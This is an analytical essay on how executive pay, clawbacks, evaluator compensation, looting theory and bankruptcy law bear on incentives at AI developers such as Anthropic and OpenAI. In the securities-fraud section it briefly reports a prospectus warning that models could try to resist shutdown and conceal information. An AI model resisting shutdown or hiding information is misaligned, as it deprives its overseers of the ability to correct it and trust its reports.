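Section 304 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, passed in 2002 after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, applies when misconduct forces a company to restate its accounts. The chief executive and chief financial officer must repay any bonuses and share-based pay they received in the year after the false accounts came out, along with their profits from selling the company's shares in that year. They must do so even if someone else committed the misconduct.

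The SEC's Rule 10D-1, adopted in 2022, covers more people and does not require misconduct. A listed company that has to restate its accounts must recover excess pay that its current and former executive officers received in the previous three years. The excess is the amount by which the wrong figures inflated their pay, and the rule covers only pay based on financial results or the share price.

Neither rule applies if a company's accounts were correct, even when its product kills people. The rules might not have helped at Bear Stearns or Lehman either, because a bank can accurately report a profit in 2006 on the same investments that bankrupt it in 2008.

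Rule 10D-1 would also not cover much of what Anthropic pays its leaders. In June 2025, Dario and Daniela Amodei each received 1,717,000 restricted stock units, which are promises of shares. At the early December price of $126 a share, each award was worth about $216 million. According to Financial Express, the awards depended on time passing and on the company's listing documents taking effect. Neither condition is a financial result, so the rule would not require the company to recover the awards even after a restatement.

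British rules for banks are closer to what AI developers would need. Since 2015, British regulators have required banks to be able to reclaim bonuses for at least seven years after awarding them. The grounds include an employee's misbehavior and a serious failure of risk management, so a bank can demand repayment even when its accounts were accurate. An AI developer could adopt a similar term that lets it reclaim bonuses from executives who release a model in breach of its safety policy.

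Britain has since loosened other parts of its system. In 2023 it abolished the limit on bankers' bonuses, which had generally been twice their fixed pay. In 2025 regulators cut the longest required wait for senior bankers' full bonuses from eight years to four. They wanted to make British banks more competitive. AI developers would probably object to any national pay rule on the same grounds, since researchers can move abroad more easily than a bank's customers can.

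Clawbacks are hard to use even when their terms are broad. The executive may have spent the money or paid tax on it, and directors may not want to sue a colleague. In an AI case, the parties would also argue at length about whether the model caused the harm and whether the executive should have known. A successful clawback would recover at most the executive's pay. In the launch example, recovering every dollar from early share sales would still leave the $1.64 billion incentive, as would a perfect holding period.

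### Bonuses for safety

A board can reward executives for caution instead of punishing them for failure. Microsoft did something like this after Chinese hackers used weaknesses in its systems to read US officials' email in 2023. From July 2024, it based one-third of the individual-performance part of each senior leader's bonus on cybersecurity. Satya Nadella, the chief executive, also asked the board to reduce his cash bonus for the previous year, and he received about $5.2 million instead of $10.7 million.

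His total pay that year was still about $79 million, most of it in shares. A $5.5 million bonus cut might embarrass a chief executive enough to matter, but it would hardly affect someone who stood to gain $1.64 billion from a launch.

Safety bonuses could have more influence on employees below the executive level than on executives. An employee whose shares would be worth $10 million after a successful launch gains about $818,000 on average if the company launches now. A $1 million bonus for holding back an unsafe model would outweigh that.

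The difficulty is deciding what to pay for. If the board rewards staff for having few incidents, staff have a reason not to report incidents. If it rewards them for completing tests, they may choose tests that the model will pass. An outside judge could help, and so could paying the bonus several years later, when people know more about what the model did. But if the risk of a disaster was only 2 percent, its absence is weak evidence that staff managed the risk well.

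None of the reported conditions on the stock awards of Anthropic's top executives concerns safety. Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei made $18 million in 2025* (2026) says that the stock units the Amodeis received this year depend partly on their staying at the company and partly on its stock market listing. Financial Express reports that Krishna Rao, the chief financial officer, has similar terms. SpaceX has promised Elon Musk shares if its market value reaches $7.5 trillion and it puts a million people on Mars. The Mars condition at least shows that a board can tie a very large award to something other than money.

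Changing Anthropic's annual awards would do little to change its founders' incentives. Dario Amodei's 2025 pay of $17.96 million is less than a thousandth of what his shares are worth. To affect him, a new rule would have to cover shares he already owns. The founders also hold a majority of the general shareholder votes, and thezvi expects them to run Anthropic more or less indefinitely, so pay reform is unlikely without their consent.

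### Paying risk evaluators in cash

Even if a company can't change the founders' shares, it could change how it pays the people who advise them. One proposal from the AI safety community is to pay only cash to everyone who judges whether a model is safe. Developers pay many of these people partly in shares, which would probably lose value if the company stopped releasing models, so warning against a launch may go against their financial interest. The employee with $10 million of shares gives up about $818,000 by persuading the company to wait, while a colleague paid entirely in cash gives up nothing.

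Paying evaluators in cash instead of shares would be fairly cheap. If each evaluator earns $850,000 a year, two-thirds of it in shares, replacing those shares with cash for 50 evaluators would cost about $28 million a year. Doing the same for 1,000 technical staff would cost nearly $570 million a year, which a start-up might struggle to find but a developer with more than $100 billion in cash could easily afford.

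Critics reply that a warning is more convincing when the person giving it could lose money by doing so. If evaluators who own shares say a model is too dangerous, their colleagues know they are not saying it lightly. Evaluators who are paid differently might also come to seem like outsiders, and the engineers might stop listening to them.

Paying evaluators in shares would give them a reason to hide bad news, though, which is a strange way to make others believe them when they report it. A company with a sound process would decide in advance how to respond to each level of danger a test might find, so its response would not depend on how loyal the evaluator seemed. Supporters of shares answer that no developer has such a process yet, so trust between colleagues still matters. That is a weak reason to pay evaluators in shares, although it is a good reason to keep them working closely with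 the engineers.

Another suggestion is to pay evaluators nothing until events prove them right, then give them a very large prize. This would exclude anyone who needed a salary. It would also fail in the most important cases. If a company cancels a launch because of a warning, the disaster that would have proved the evaluator right never happens, and the evaluator is never paid.

The more serious problem is that evaluators usually don't make the final decision. An evaluator paid in cash may still report to an executive with billions of dollars in shares, and may worry about losing the job or missing a promotion. At Anthropic, Jared Kaplan, a founder who became the officer responsible for its safety policy in October 2024, has more than 240 million shares, according to Financial Express. Paying him only in cash would require persuading him to give up shares worth about $30 billion.

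Some of Anthropic's overseers are already paid roughly as recommended. Financial Express reports that Neil "Buddy" Shah, who chairs the Long-Term Benefit Trust, receives a fixed annual fee. But directors who don't work for the company will receive $100,000 a year in cash and, starting with the 2027 annual meeting, $325,000 in stock, so about three-quarters of their basic pay will be in shares. The sums are small for directors such as Vas Narasimhan, who also runs the drug company Novartis, but there is no obvious need to pay a safety-minded board mostly in shares.

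### The Anthropic founders' pledge

Anthropic's seven founders pledged in the listing documents to dedicate 80 percent of their personal Anthropic equity to charitable causes, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. This could remove much of their personal interest in the share price. Dario Amodei had described the pledge slightly more broadly in a January 2026 essay, as covering 80 percent of their wealth. At $126 a share, he would give away about $24 billion and keep about $6 billion.

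American courts often refuse to enforce a promise to give to charity unless the charity gave something in return or relied on the promise, for instance by starting work on a building. If a founder promises money to charitable causes in general, no particular charity has an obvious right to sue. Investors could claim fraud if the founder never meant to keep the promise, but a later change of mind is not normally fraud. A founder who wanted to be bound could transfer shares now to a foundation or an irrevocable trust.

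The pledge could also conflict with Anthropic's rules on control. The Straits Times reports that a founder who sells too many shares can lose their place in the company that holds the founders' votes. This gives founders a reason to keep their shares. If donated shares counted as sold, a founder might have to choose between fulfilling the pledge quickly and keeping a vote.

If the founders keep their word, they will gain much less from a launch. In the launch example, an executive who will give away 80 percent of a 2 percent stake personally gains about $330 million by launching, instead of $1.64 billion. But the executive would also lose less in a disaster, and the odds have not changed, so a purely selfish executive would still launch.

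People who plan to give their money away usually still want the sum to be large. A founder who cares deeply about curing a disease, for example, may believe that an extra billion dollars would help. Planning to give can even make a person more willing to gamble, because a large charity might use a tenth billion nearly as well as the first. Someone who planned to spend the money on themselves would have little reason to risk nine billion dollars for a tenth, since it would add almost nothing to their comfort.

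A generous person should also care about the people a disaster would hurt. Launching adds about $1.3 billion on average to the executive's donations and costs everyone else a net $262 billion. For the donations to justify launching, each dollar given away would have to do about 200 times as much good as a dollar left with its owner. Some donors claim that gifts to the world's poorest people do about that much good, but those people would be among the victims of a global disaster.

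## How insiders can profit from a company that fails

The executive in the launch example wants the launch to succeed and would lose a fortune in a disaster. But looters can do best when their company collapses financially, if they take out enough money first.

### How looting works

Akerlof and Romer model a company at three dates. At the first, the owners put in some money, borrow the rest and buy assets. At the second, the assets produce some cash and the owners decide how much to pay themselves, borrowing more if they need to. At the third, the assets make their last payment, the company repays what it can, and the owners keep anything left over.

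The owners normally gain nothing by paying themselves early. Each dollar they take at the second date adds a dollar plus interest to the company's debts, which reduces their final payment by the same amount. But because of limited liability, that payment can't fall below zero. Once the owners have taken more than the company is worth, taking another dollar doesn't reduce their final payment.

Owners loot a company when the most they can pay themselves before anyone stops them is more than the company would be worth to them if they ran it as well as possible. They then choose whatever assets raise the amount they can pay themselves, even terrible ones.

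Suppose a small savings bank has $100 million in cash and owes its depositors $95 million, so its owners have $5 million in equity. The law lets the owners pay themselves whatever equity the accounts show. They have the bank lend $40 million to a friend to build offices that nobody needs. The friend hands back $7 million of the loan as fees and interest over the first two years. The bank records that $7 million as profit, although it is the bank's own money. The accounts now show $12 million in equity, which the owners pay themselves. The friend then defaults, and the offices sell for $13 million.

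| In millions of dollars | Honest running | Looting | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owners receive | 5 | 12 | +7 |
| Depositors or their insurer receive | 95 | 68 | −27 |
| Total | 100 | 80 | −20 |

The owners gain $7 million, the creditors lose $27 million, and the $20 million difference is wasted on useless offices. The owners would still have preferred the offices if the bank could instead have earned $4 million from a sound project, which would have made their equity worth $9 million.

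Accurate accounts would prevent this, because the owners could then pay themselves only the $5 million the bank really had. A rule that makes owners leave some equity in the business also helps. In this example, looting would then be profitable only if the fake profit exceeded the equity they had to leave. The threat of punishment can also deter looting. Akerlof and Romer subtract the expected cost of prosecution from M, so these owners would stay honest if they expected fines and legal bills to cost them more than $7 million on average.

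### The savings and loan crisis

By 1980, American thrifts together owed over $100 billion more than their assets were worth, largely because interest rates had risen after they made long-term loans. The government loosened the rules instead of covering the losses. By January 1982 it had cut the equity that thrifts needed from 5 percent of their assets to 3 percent, and it gave new thrifts 20 years to reach that level. It let one person own a whole thrift, though earlier rules had required at least 400 shareholders. It also let thrifts offer any interest rate to attract deposits, and insured depositors had little reason to ask what happened to their money.

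Making loans like the one in the example became known as the "Texas strategy". At Empire Savings and Loan in Mesquite, Texas, a group of developers and thrift owners sold land back and forth at rising prices, and a friendly appraiser used those sales as proof of the land's value. Empire eventually paid finder's fees to anyone who brought in a new borrower. Some of the finished buildings in Texas were of such poor quality that they were bulldozed.

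Looting can also mislead honest businesses. According to Akerlof and Romer, builders in Dallas took rising land prices as a sign of real demand. In 1986, 32 percent of the area's office space was empty, yet builders put up another 14 million square feet.

It cost about $54 billion to clean up the thrifts where investigators had the strongest evidence of fraud. Akerlof and Romer also compare thrifts owned by shareholders with mutual thrifts, which belonged to their depositors and gave insiders fewer ways to take money out. Between 1983 and 1988, 26.8 percent of the shareholder-owned thrifts failed, compared with 8.1 percent of the mutuals. Akerlof and Romer estimate that if every thrift had behaved like a mutual, the cleanup would have cost about $60 billion in 1993 dollars instead of $140 billion.

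The economists Robert Hall and N. Gregory Mankiw, whose comments appeared with the paper, were not convinced that looting explained most of this. The $54 billion is the cost of the failures, and the owners may have received much less. Hall pointed out that the account of Empire leaves out whether its owners received anything. He thought carelessness could explain many of the losses, although he found the comparison with mutuals more persuasive.

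Mankiw argued that if looting was the main motive, the owners of failed thrifts should still be rich, and the paper hadn't shown that they were. He added that someone gambling on success would also be wise to take money out in case the gamble failed. He suggested that if the price of oil had doubled in 1986 instead of halving, the same Texas lenders might have become famous for their foresight.

The comparison with mutuals is good evidence that bad incentives made the crisis much more expensive. It doesn't show whether looting or gambling was responsible, because shareholders had more to gain from either than depositors did.

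### Could insiders loot an AI developer?

The model requires accounts that overstate what a company has, creditors who don't watch or who expect a rescue, and a way to pay insiders before the losses appear. On the available evidence, Anthropic does not meet these conditions. OpenAI publishes much less, so outsiders can't judge it as confidently.

A looted company would be short of cash, and Anthropic has a great deal of it. Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus* reports that the company had raised $141.1 billion since its founding. At the end of June 2026, its cash and short-term investments equaled 93 percent of that amount.

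Anthropic's founders can get paid early by selling shares, but the money comes from the buyers rather than the company. While the founders still hold most of their shares, they would gain nothing from a default unless those shares were almost worthless anyway. They will be free to sell the rest by November 2027, so they could eventually take out more than their shares turn out to be worth, and the investors who bought the shares would bear the loss. Selling shares lets insiders profit from a company that later fails without looting it, and several executives at Bear Stearns profited this way. Tender offers work the same way when outside investors buy the shares.

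Unlike the accounts of a looted thrift, which made it look healthier than it was, Anthropic's accounts make the company look worse than it is. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* reports a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026, including a $94 billion accounting charge. The charge arose mainly because Anthropic had issued notes that investors could exchange for shares, and the notes became more valuable as the company did. The thrifts' owners needed inflated profits to justify paying themselves, and reporting a loss this large would not have helped them justify those payments.

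The assumed useful life of AI chips would be a better place to look for inflated profits. Suppose a company borrows $120 million to buy chips and spreads the cost over six years, or $20 million a year. If the chips are obsolete after four years, their true cost is $30 million a year, so the company overstates its profit by $10 million a year. By the end of the fourth year, its owners could have paid themselves the extra $40 million, while the worthless chips would still be on the books at $40 million. Auditors of any company that owns a lot of chips should check this assumption. It will matter more at Anthropic as the company begins to buy some of its own chips, which *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) describes as totally new.

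### Anthropic's and OpenAI's compute commitments

Anthropic has promised to buy far more computing power than it could pay for today. The company's own figure for these commitments on November 10 was $900.9 billion, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Commentators often cite roughly $800 billion, an outside estimate from before the company published a total. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045 as Electricity Costs* traces one version, $807 billion, to MarketWatch and warns that it mixes firm commitments with possible spending.

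Anthropic must pay $70.7 billion of this in the year to September 2027. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that the company expects a total of $451.6 billion to fall due before the end of 2030. The bills after the first year therefore average about $117 billion a year. Revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, or $68 billion a year at that rate, so it would have to grow a lot just to cover the bills Anthropic has already agreed to.

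Anthropic has committed to billions in compute spending, but its customers can leave at any time, as Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. Its results can also change quickly. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that the $567 million third-quarter loss followed a profit of $974 million in the previous quarter.

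These commitments could bankrupt Anthropic if its growth stopped, but they don't give insiders anything to loot. The savings bank's owners had $95 million of depositors' cash to misuse, while a promise to buy computing power brings in no cash. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion whether or not it uses the capacity, but pays only as they deliver it. If Anthropic collapsed in 2029, the cloud companies would lose the sales they had expected for later years, but could rent at least some of the capacity to other customers.

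The commitments are a huge bet on growth, which is much closer to risk-shifting than to looting.

OpenAI has made a similar bet. Chang (2026), in *OpenAI IPO filing exposes US$665bn spending web and Altman conflict risks*, reported in June that the company had filed confidentially for a stock-market listing. Press reports describe the $665 billion in that title as purchase commitments, but without a public prospectus, outsiders can't tell how much of it OpenAI could cancel. OpenAI has put off its listing until 2027, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs to build*, so the prospectus will take a while.

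### Suppliers that also lend

Some of Anthropic's suppliers help it pay for what it buys from them, which is closer to the lending in the model. In a $63 billion deal announced in October 2026, a new company buys Broadcom chips and networking equipment with money from Blackstone and several banks, then leases them to Anthropic. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom covers part of the loss, as UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* explains.

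Suppose Anthropic defaults while it still owes $60 billion, and the used equipment sells for only $30 billion. Broadcom has promised to make up the difference between the sale price and 72.5 percent of the debt, so it pays $13.5 billion. The lenders recover $43.5 billion and lose $16.5 billion. These lenders would lose billions before Broadcom paid anything, so unlike insured depositors at a thrift, who could expect to lose nothing, they have good reason to check whether Anthropic can pay. Broadcom does too, since it could owe as much as $43 billion.

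Under another agreement, Anthropic can cover some of its lease payments by giving Broadcom up to $42 billion of notes that can convert into shares. The notes normally pay 9 percent interest. If Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions, the rate rises to 13 percent and the notes convert at 85 percent of the market price, so Broadcom would get about $118 of shares for every $100 it was owed. A creditor that negotiates terms like these is paying close attention, but the terms could also make a bad year worse, because interest would rise just when Anthropic had less revenue to pay it.

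Suppliers also invest in the company. Broadcom, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft were among the business partners in a $26 billion private share sale alongside the November listing. Amazon has offered a credit facility that becomes available as Amazon delivers computing capacity, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up* by capefearadvisors.

Akerlof and Romer give one reason to worry about such arrangements. A looter looks for partners who will sign contracts that seem valuable now but that nobody will honor. When a supplier announces an enormous order, its share price may rise, and its executives could sell their shares long before the customer has to pay. Investors might also mistake an order partly funded by the supplier for independent demand, much as the Dallas builders misread land prices.

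But the suppliers have to build data centers and deliver working machines before most of the money arrives, so faking an order this way would be very expensive. Anthropic also has billions of dollars in revenue from other customers. The greater danger is that several companies fail together. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a finance professor quoted by UA.News, says that supplier guarantees may reduce the risk to each lender while concentrating it in the wider financial system.

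### The dispute over a federal backstop

A government promise to cover AI companies' debts would make today's developers much more like the thrifts. In November 2025, Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, told a *Wall Street Journal* conference that a federal "backstop" could help companies finance chips. She soon wrote that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop and that the word had muddied her point. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser at the time, responded that there would be "no federal bailout for AI". He argued that the country had at least five major developers, so if one failed, others would replace it.

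Sam Altman then wrote that OpenAI did not have or want government guarantees for its data centers. He said it had discussed loan guarantees for building US chip factories that other companies would own. The week before the conference, OpenAI had also asked the government to extend a tax credit for chip manufacturing to AI data centers.

A tax credit makes a data center cheaper whether or not the project succeeds, so the lender can still lose money and has to judge the risk. But a lender with a full guarantee, which pays only when the borrower fails, can stop checking the risk, as the thrifts' depositors did.

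A public refusal doesn't rule out a rescue. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two American mortgage companies, told investors for years that the government did not guarantee their debts, but the government rescued them in 2008. Officials might also decide that a large developer was too important to national security to let fail, although Sacks's point about its rivals would count against that.

Interest rates are a better guide to what lenders expect. Lenders who were sure of a rescue would accept little more than the rate the government pays on its own debt. thezvi reports that Anthropic's bonds are rated BB+, one notch below investment grade, and that its junior debt seems to trade at around 8.5 percent. If the government could borrow at 4.5 percent, a full guarantee on $100 billion of such debt would save the company about $4 billion a year. Lenders are still charging for the risk that Anthropic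 will default and nobody will cover their losses, so Anthropic does not meet the model's condition about creditors.

### License-and-hire deals

In a license-and-hire deal, a large company pays for the right to use a start-up's technology and hires its founders, while the start-up continues to exist. The founders can make a lot of money this way even if their company is struggling. Most of the terms are private, so the sums below come from press reports.

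| Start-up | Buyer and date | Reported payment | Who moved | Who was left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection | Microsoft, March 2024 | $650 million | Two of the three founders and most of about 70 staff | A small company selling AI to businesses |
| Character.AI | Google, August 2024 | $2.7 billion | Both founders and about 30 staff | Most of the staff and the chatbot business |
| Windsurf | Google, July 2025 | $2.4 billion | The chief executive, a co-founder and about 40 staff | About 250 staff |

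Inflection raised more than $1 billion but struggled to turn its chatbot into a business. Its early investors reportedly got back about 1.5 times what they put in, and later investors about 1.1 times. Mustafa Suleyman, its chief executive, became head of Microsoft's consumer AI business.

Character.AI's investors reportedly received about two and a half times the value of their shares at the previous funding round, and its staff were paid for shares they had already earned. Noam Shazeer, one of the founders, made hundreds of millions of dollars.

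The Windsurf deal caused more anger. According to press reports, Google paid investors and the people it hired, while staff who had joined Windsurf in the previous year initially got nothing. Three days later, another start-up, Cognition, bought the rest of Windsurf. It gave every remaining employee part of the proceeds and waived the usual waiting period before they fully owned their shares. Within weeks it laid off about 30 of them and offered the others money to leave.

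These deals can shift money from other shareholders to the founders, because the founders help negotiate how to divide the payment between the license fee and their new pay. Suppose a buyer is willing to spend $1 billion. In an ordinary acquisition, a founder with 20 percent of the shares gets $200 million, and an engineer with 0.1 percent gets $1 million. Now suppose the buyer pays a $500 million license fee, which the start-up distributes to its shareholders, and spends the other $500 million on pay for the people it hires. The founder gets $100 million from the fee and perhaps $200 million in pay. The engineer gets $500,000 if the buyer doesn't hire them.

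Investors usually do better than the engineer because they have more bargaining power. They often sit on the start-up's board, can threaten to block or challenge the deal, and hold preferred stock that puts them ahead of ordinary staff in a sale. The founders will probably also want money from the same investors again.

None of this is looting in Akerlof and Romer's sense. Microsoft and Google supplied the money, so the start-ups' creditors were no worse off and may have been better off. The founders' new pay was partly for future work, and without a deal, a start-up that was running out of money might have left everyone with less. But founders who expect a large company to hire them on similarly generous terms if their own company falters have less to fear from gambling with it.

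Insiders who profit may still be held responsible for public harm. In October 2024, two months after the Google deal, the mother of a teenage boy who had died by suicide sued Character.AI, both of its founders and Google, alleging that the chatbot had contributed to his death. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026.

### The collapse of Builder.ai

Builder.ai was a British start-up that promised to make building an app nearly as easy as ordering a pizza, with AI doing much of the work. It sold software services and did not train advanced general-purpose models, so it was not a developer in the same sense as OpenAI or Anthropic. Its backers included Microsoft and Qatar's sovereign wealth fund, and investors once valued it at about $1.5 billion.

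Builder.ai had overstated its projected 2024 sales by 300 percent, according to Bloomberg Law's *Builder.ai Files for Bankruptcy After Creditors Seize Accounts* (2025). Press reports put the forecast at $220 million, which would make the true figure a quarter of that, about $55 million. The overstatement was one reason creditors seized most of the cash in the company's bank accounts. One lender, Viola Credit, reportedly took $37 million and left about $5 million. In June 2025 Builder.ai filed for bankruptcy in the United States under Chapter 7, in which a trustee sells the remaining assets and pays the creditors.

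Unnamed sources told Bloomberg that Builder.ai had faked business with VerSe, an Indian media company, to inflate its sales. VerSe denied the allegation. Two companies can fake business by billing each other similar amounts for work that neither does. Both then report higher sales, although the bills roughly cancel out.

The inflated forecast suggests weak accounting checks, which looters need. But unlike the thrifts' depositors, the creditors acted quickly once they learned the true figures, and the lender that took the cash recovered money that other creditors might have shared. Amazon and Microsoft were reportedly owed more than $100 million between them for cloud services, and most of the staff lost their jobs.

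No one has established that insiders made money from the collapse. Someone who inflates sales may be looting the company or trying to keep it running until real customers arrive. Executives who kept their shares until the end would have lost whatever those shares had been worth. AI companies also fail for more ordinary reasons, such as the cost of running their systems, which Archer (2024) describes in *The Future Of AI May Lead Straight To Bankruptcy Court* as a problem across the sector.

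Showing that insiders looted Builder.ai would require tracing their salaries, bonuses and loans, and any payments to companies they owned. The trustee can examine what Builder.ai paid out and may be able to recover some of it for creditors.

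## What can be recovered after a collapse

In a liquidation under Chapter 7 of the US Bankruptcy Code, like Builder.ai's, a trustee collects what the company still owns and divides it among its creditors. In a reorganization under Chapter 11, the company usually keeps running itself and takes on the trustee's powers, so its board may have to decide whether to sue the company's own insiders. In both cases, the trustee or the company can reverse some of the payments made before the bankruptcy.

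### What a trustee can undo

| Transfer | What the trustee must prove | How long before the bankruptcy filing |
|---|---|---|
| Made to defeat creditors | Intent | Two years under federal law, usually four under state law |
| Made for less than fair value | The company was insolvent or left short of capital | Two years under federal law, usually four under state law |
| Repayment of a debt to an insider | The company was insolvent, and the insider got more than a liquidation would have paid | One year |
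| Repayment of a debt to anyone else | The company was insolvent, and the creditor got more than a liquidation would have paid | 90 days |

Section 548 of the U.S. Code's *Title 11—Bankruptcy* contains the federal rules on the first two kinds. Lawyers call both fraudulent transfers, although a transfer for less than fair value need not involve dishonesty.

Suppose the town downstream threatens to sue Ana's company over the leak, and she has the company give its spare land to her brother. People rarely write down that they mean to cheat their creditors, so courts infer the intent from circumstances such as a threatened lawsuit or a secret gift to a relative.

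Suppose the company has $3.5 million of assets and $4 million of debts, and pays Ana a $300,000 dividend. The company gets nothing in return for a dividend, so the trustee can recover it even if Ana honestly thought the business was healthy. The trustee can also recover it without proving insolvency if the dividend left the company with unreasonably little capital, or if the company expected to run up debts it couldn't pay. Since 2005, a trustee has also been able to challenge an overgenerous payment made to an insider under an employment contract and outside the ordinary course of business, even if the company was solvent.

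Anyone who gave something of value in good faith in exchange for a payment can keep the payment up to that value. According to SBLI, which trains bankruptcy lawyers, a trustee who wins can recover the money from the first recipient, whoever benefited from the payment, or later recipients, with some exceptions.

Section 547 of the U.S. Code's *Title 11—Bankruptcy* (2024) lets a trustee recover some of the debt repayments a company made before going bankrupt. Suppose Ana, an executive, lent her company $200,000, and it repaid her in full eight months before going bankrupt, while its suppliers end up with half of what they are owed. The trustee can take the $200,000 back, and Ana then has to claim it alongside the suppliers. A supplier repaid at the same time as Ana could have kept the money.

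Insiders include directors, officers and people who control the company, according to the law firm Jones Walker. Until 1984 the trustee also had to show that the insider had reason to believe the company was insolvent, but the Justice Department's *Civil Resource Manual 58 Avoidance Powers* notes that Congress removed that requirement. Courts presume insolvency only for the last 90 days, so the trustee has to prove it for earlier payments. Routine payments, such as normal salaries, are usually safe from recovery.

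A trustee can also use state law if at least one actual creditor could have challenged the transfer under it. State rules largely parallel section 548, as the American Bankruptcy Institute's *The Trustees Power to Avoid Fraudulent Transfers* explains, but most allow four years. For intentional transfers, many add a year from when a creditor could reasonably have discovered what happened.

### Buybacks and sales to outside investors

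All these rules apply to the bankrupt company's own property. A company that buys back shares pays with its own money, and if it is insolvent, those shares are worth nothing to its creditors. A trustee can therefore argue that the company received nothing in return. When a founder sells shares to an outside investor, the company's property doesn't change, so the trustee has nothing to recover.

To recover money from Anthropic's 2025 buyback, a trustee would have to show that the company was insolvent or short of capital at the time, which would be very hard. Investors had just valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion, and it ended the year with $20.28 billion in cash and short-term investments, according to its prospectus. McKay notes in *Anthropic Launches First Employee Share Buyback at $61.5 Billion Valuation* that the company was still burning cash, but a company can lose money and still own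 far more than it owes.

Time is also running out, because the two-year federal period for the buyback ends around mid-2027 and a four-year state period would end two years later. The sums were also small. Each founder could sell at most $2 million, so all seven together could have received at most $14 million.

Outside investors have paid for the larger share sales. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans Employee Tender Offer at $350 Billion Valuation* reported in February 2026 that the company was arranging another sale of employees' shares. Outlook Business' *Anthropic Opens $5–6Bn Employee Share Sale at $350Bn Valuation* describes an offer of $5 billion to $6 billion, open to people with at least a year at the company, with outside investors as the buyers. The founders' $1.96 billion in November came from the underwriters. If Anthropic went bankrupt next year, fraudulent-transfer law would not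 reach any of that money, because it did not come from the company.

Share withholding falls between the two. When Anthropic withheld 345,011 of Dario Amodei's shares for tax, it would normally have had to pay the tax authorities in cash, much as if it had bought the shares from him. A trustee could examine such a payment, but Anthropic could answer that it was part of his pay for work he had done.

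Anthropic's $900.9 billion in commitments don't make it insolvent, since it gets computing power in return for most of the money. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Founders Pocket $2B* reports that the company had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September 2026 and expected its resources to last at least another 12 months. But if demand for AI collapsed, Anthropic would owe money for computing power it couldn't use, and a court might count much of the commitment as a loss.

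Shareholders could still keep the money from a buyback even if the company was insolvent when it paid them. Section 546(e) protects many payments for shares that pass through banks or brokers, unless the trustee proves that the company made the payment within the two-year federal period and intended to defeat creditors. The newspaper company Tribune paid shareholders more than $8 billion in a 2007 buyout and went bankrupt the following year. In 2019 a federal appeals court held that section 546(e) protected those payments from claims that Tribune had received too little in return. A developer that used a bank to handle its buyback might get the same protection.

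### What securities-fraud law adds

An investor who was misled into overpaying for shares can sue, even though the company's creditors can't recover the price the investor paid. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, buyers of newly listed shares can sue the company, its directors and the underwriters over an important false statement or omission in the registration statement. Buyers don't have to prove a deliberate lie, but directors can escape liability by showing that they investigated carefully. Someone who paid $83 a share and sold at $43 after the truth came out could claim up to $40 a share.

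Rule 10b-5 covers private share sales too, but the buyer has to prove that the seller knew a statement was false or was reckless about it. Insider-trading law also applies to someone who sells while hiding important information. An executive who sold after seeing an alarming test result, for example, could have to pay an amount equal to the loss they avoided, plus a penalty of up to three times that amount.

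Section 11 and Rule 10b-5 protect people who traded shares, so a patient hurt by an AI system could not recover anything under them. They also depend on investors having been misled. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its models could try to resist being shut down and could conceal information, which would make it harder for investors to claim later that they weren't told of these risks. The deadlines are also short. A section 11 claim expires at the latest three years after the offering, and a 10b-5 claim five years after the fraud.

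### People harmed years later

Suppose a developer buys back $10 billion of shares from its executives in 2027, a hidden flaw in its model causes a disaster in 2031, and the company goes bankrupt in 2032. The federal lookback period goes back only to 2030 and most state periods only to 2028, so the executives would normally keep the $10 billion.

Even a much longer period might not help, because the company was probably solvent when it paid. Jones Walker quotes an appeals court ruling that courts must discount a debt that may never arise by the probability that it will. The company in the launch example is worth $1 trillion after launching a model with a 2 percent chance of causing a $20 trillion disaster. If a court counted the possible disaster as a debt at all, it would value that debt at $400 billion. The company could pay its owners almost $600 billion and still be solvent on that calculation.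 The trustee could argue that this left too little capital, but a company with $400 billion left and no history of disasters would have a good defense.

Victims who file claims in a developer's bankruptcy rank with the other unsecured creditors. People whose injuries appear after the money is gone may get nothing, unless the court has set some aside for future claims, as courts have done in asbestos cases.

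The company's remaining property could also be hard to sell. Morgan Lewis' *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI* (2026) explains that a developer may depend on licensed data and software that it can't transfer without the licensor's consent, and that copyright may not protect purely AI-generated work. Courts have almost no experience selling such assets. The model would normally be valuable, but few buyers would want one that had just caused a disaster.

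### The Sacklers and Purdue Pharma

The Sackler family owned Purdue Pharma, which made the opioid painkiller OxyContin. In 2007 a Purdue affiliate pleaded guilty to misleading doctors and patients about how addictive the drug was. Over roughly the next decade, the family took about $11 billion out of the company, about three-quarters of its assets. The Supreme Court's majority later wrote that the family had feared lawsuits would eventually reach them. Several billion dollars went to taxes, and much of the rest went into trusts and companies abroad.

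Purdue filed for bankruptcy in September 2019, so the two-year federal lookback period began in September 2017, after Purdue had paid the Sacklers most of the money. A four-year state period would have gone back to 2015, and New York's six-year period at the time to 2013. The Sacklers denied wrongdoing and the dispute was settled, so no court decided whether the payments were fraudulent transfers.

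Under the original plan, the family would have paid $4.3 billion, later raised to as much as $6 billion. In return, the court would have ended all civil claims against the family over opioids, including those of people who had not agreed to give them up. The plan offered individual victims between $3,500 and $48,000 before legal fees.

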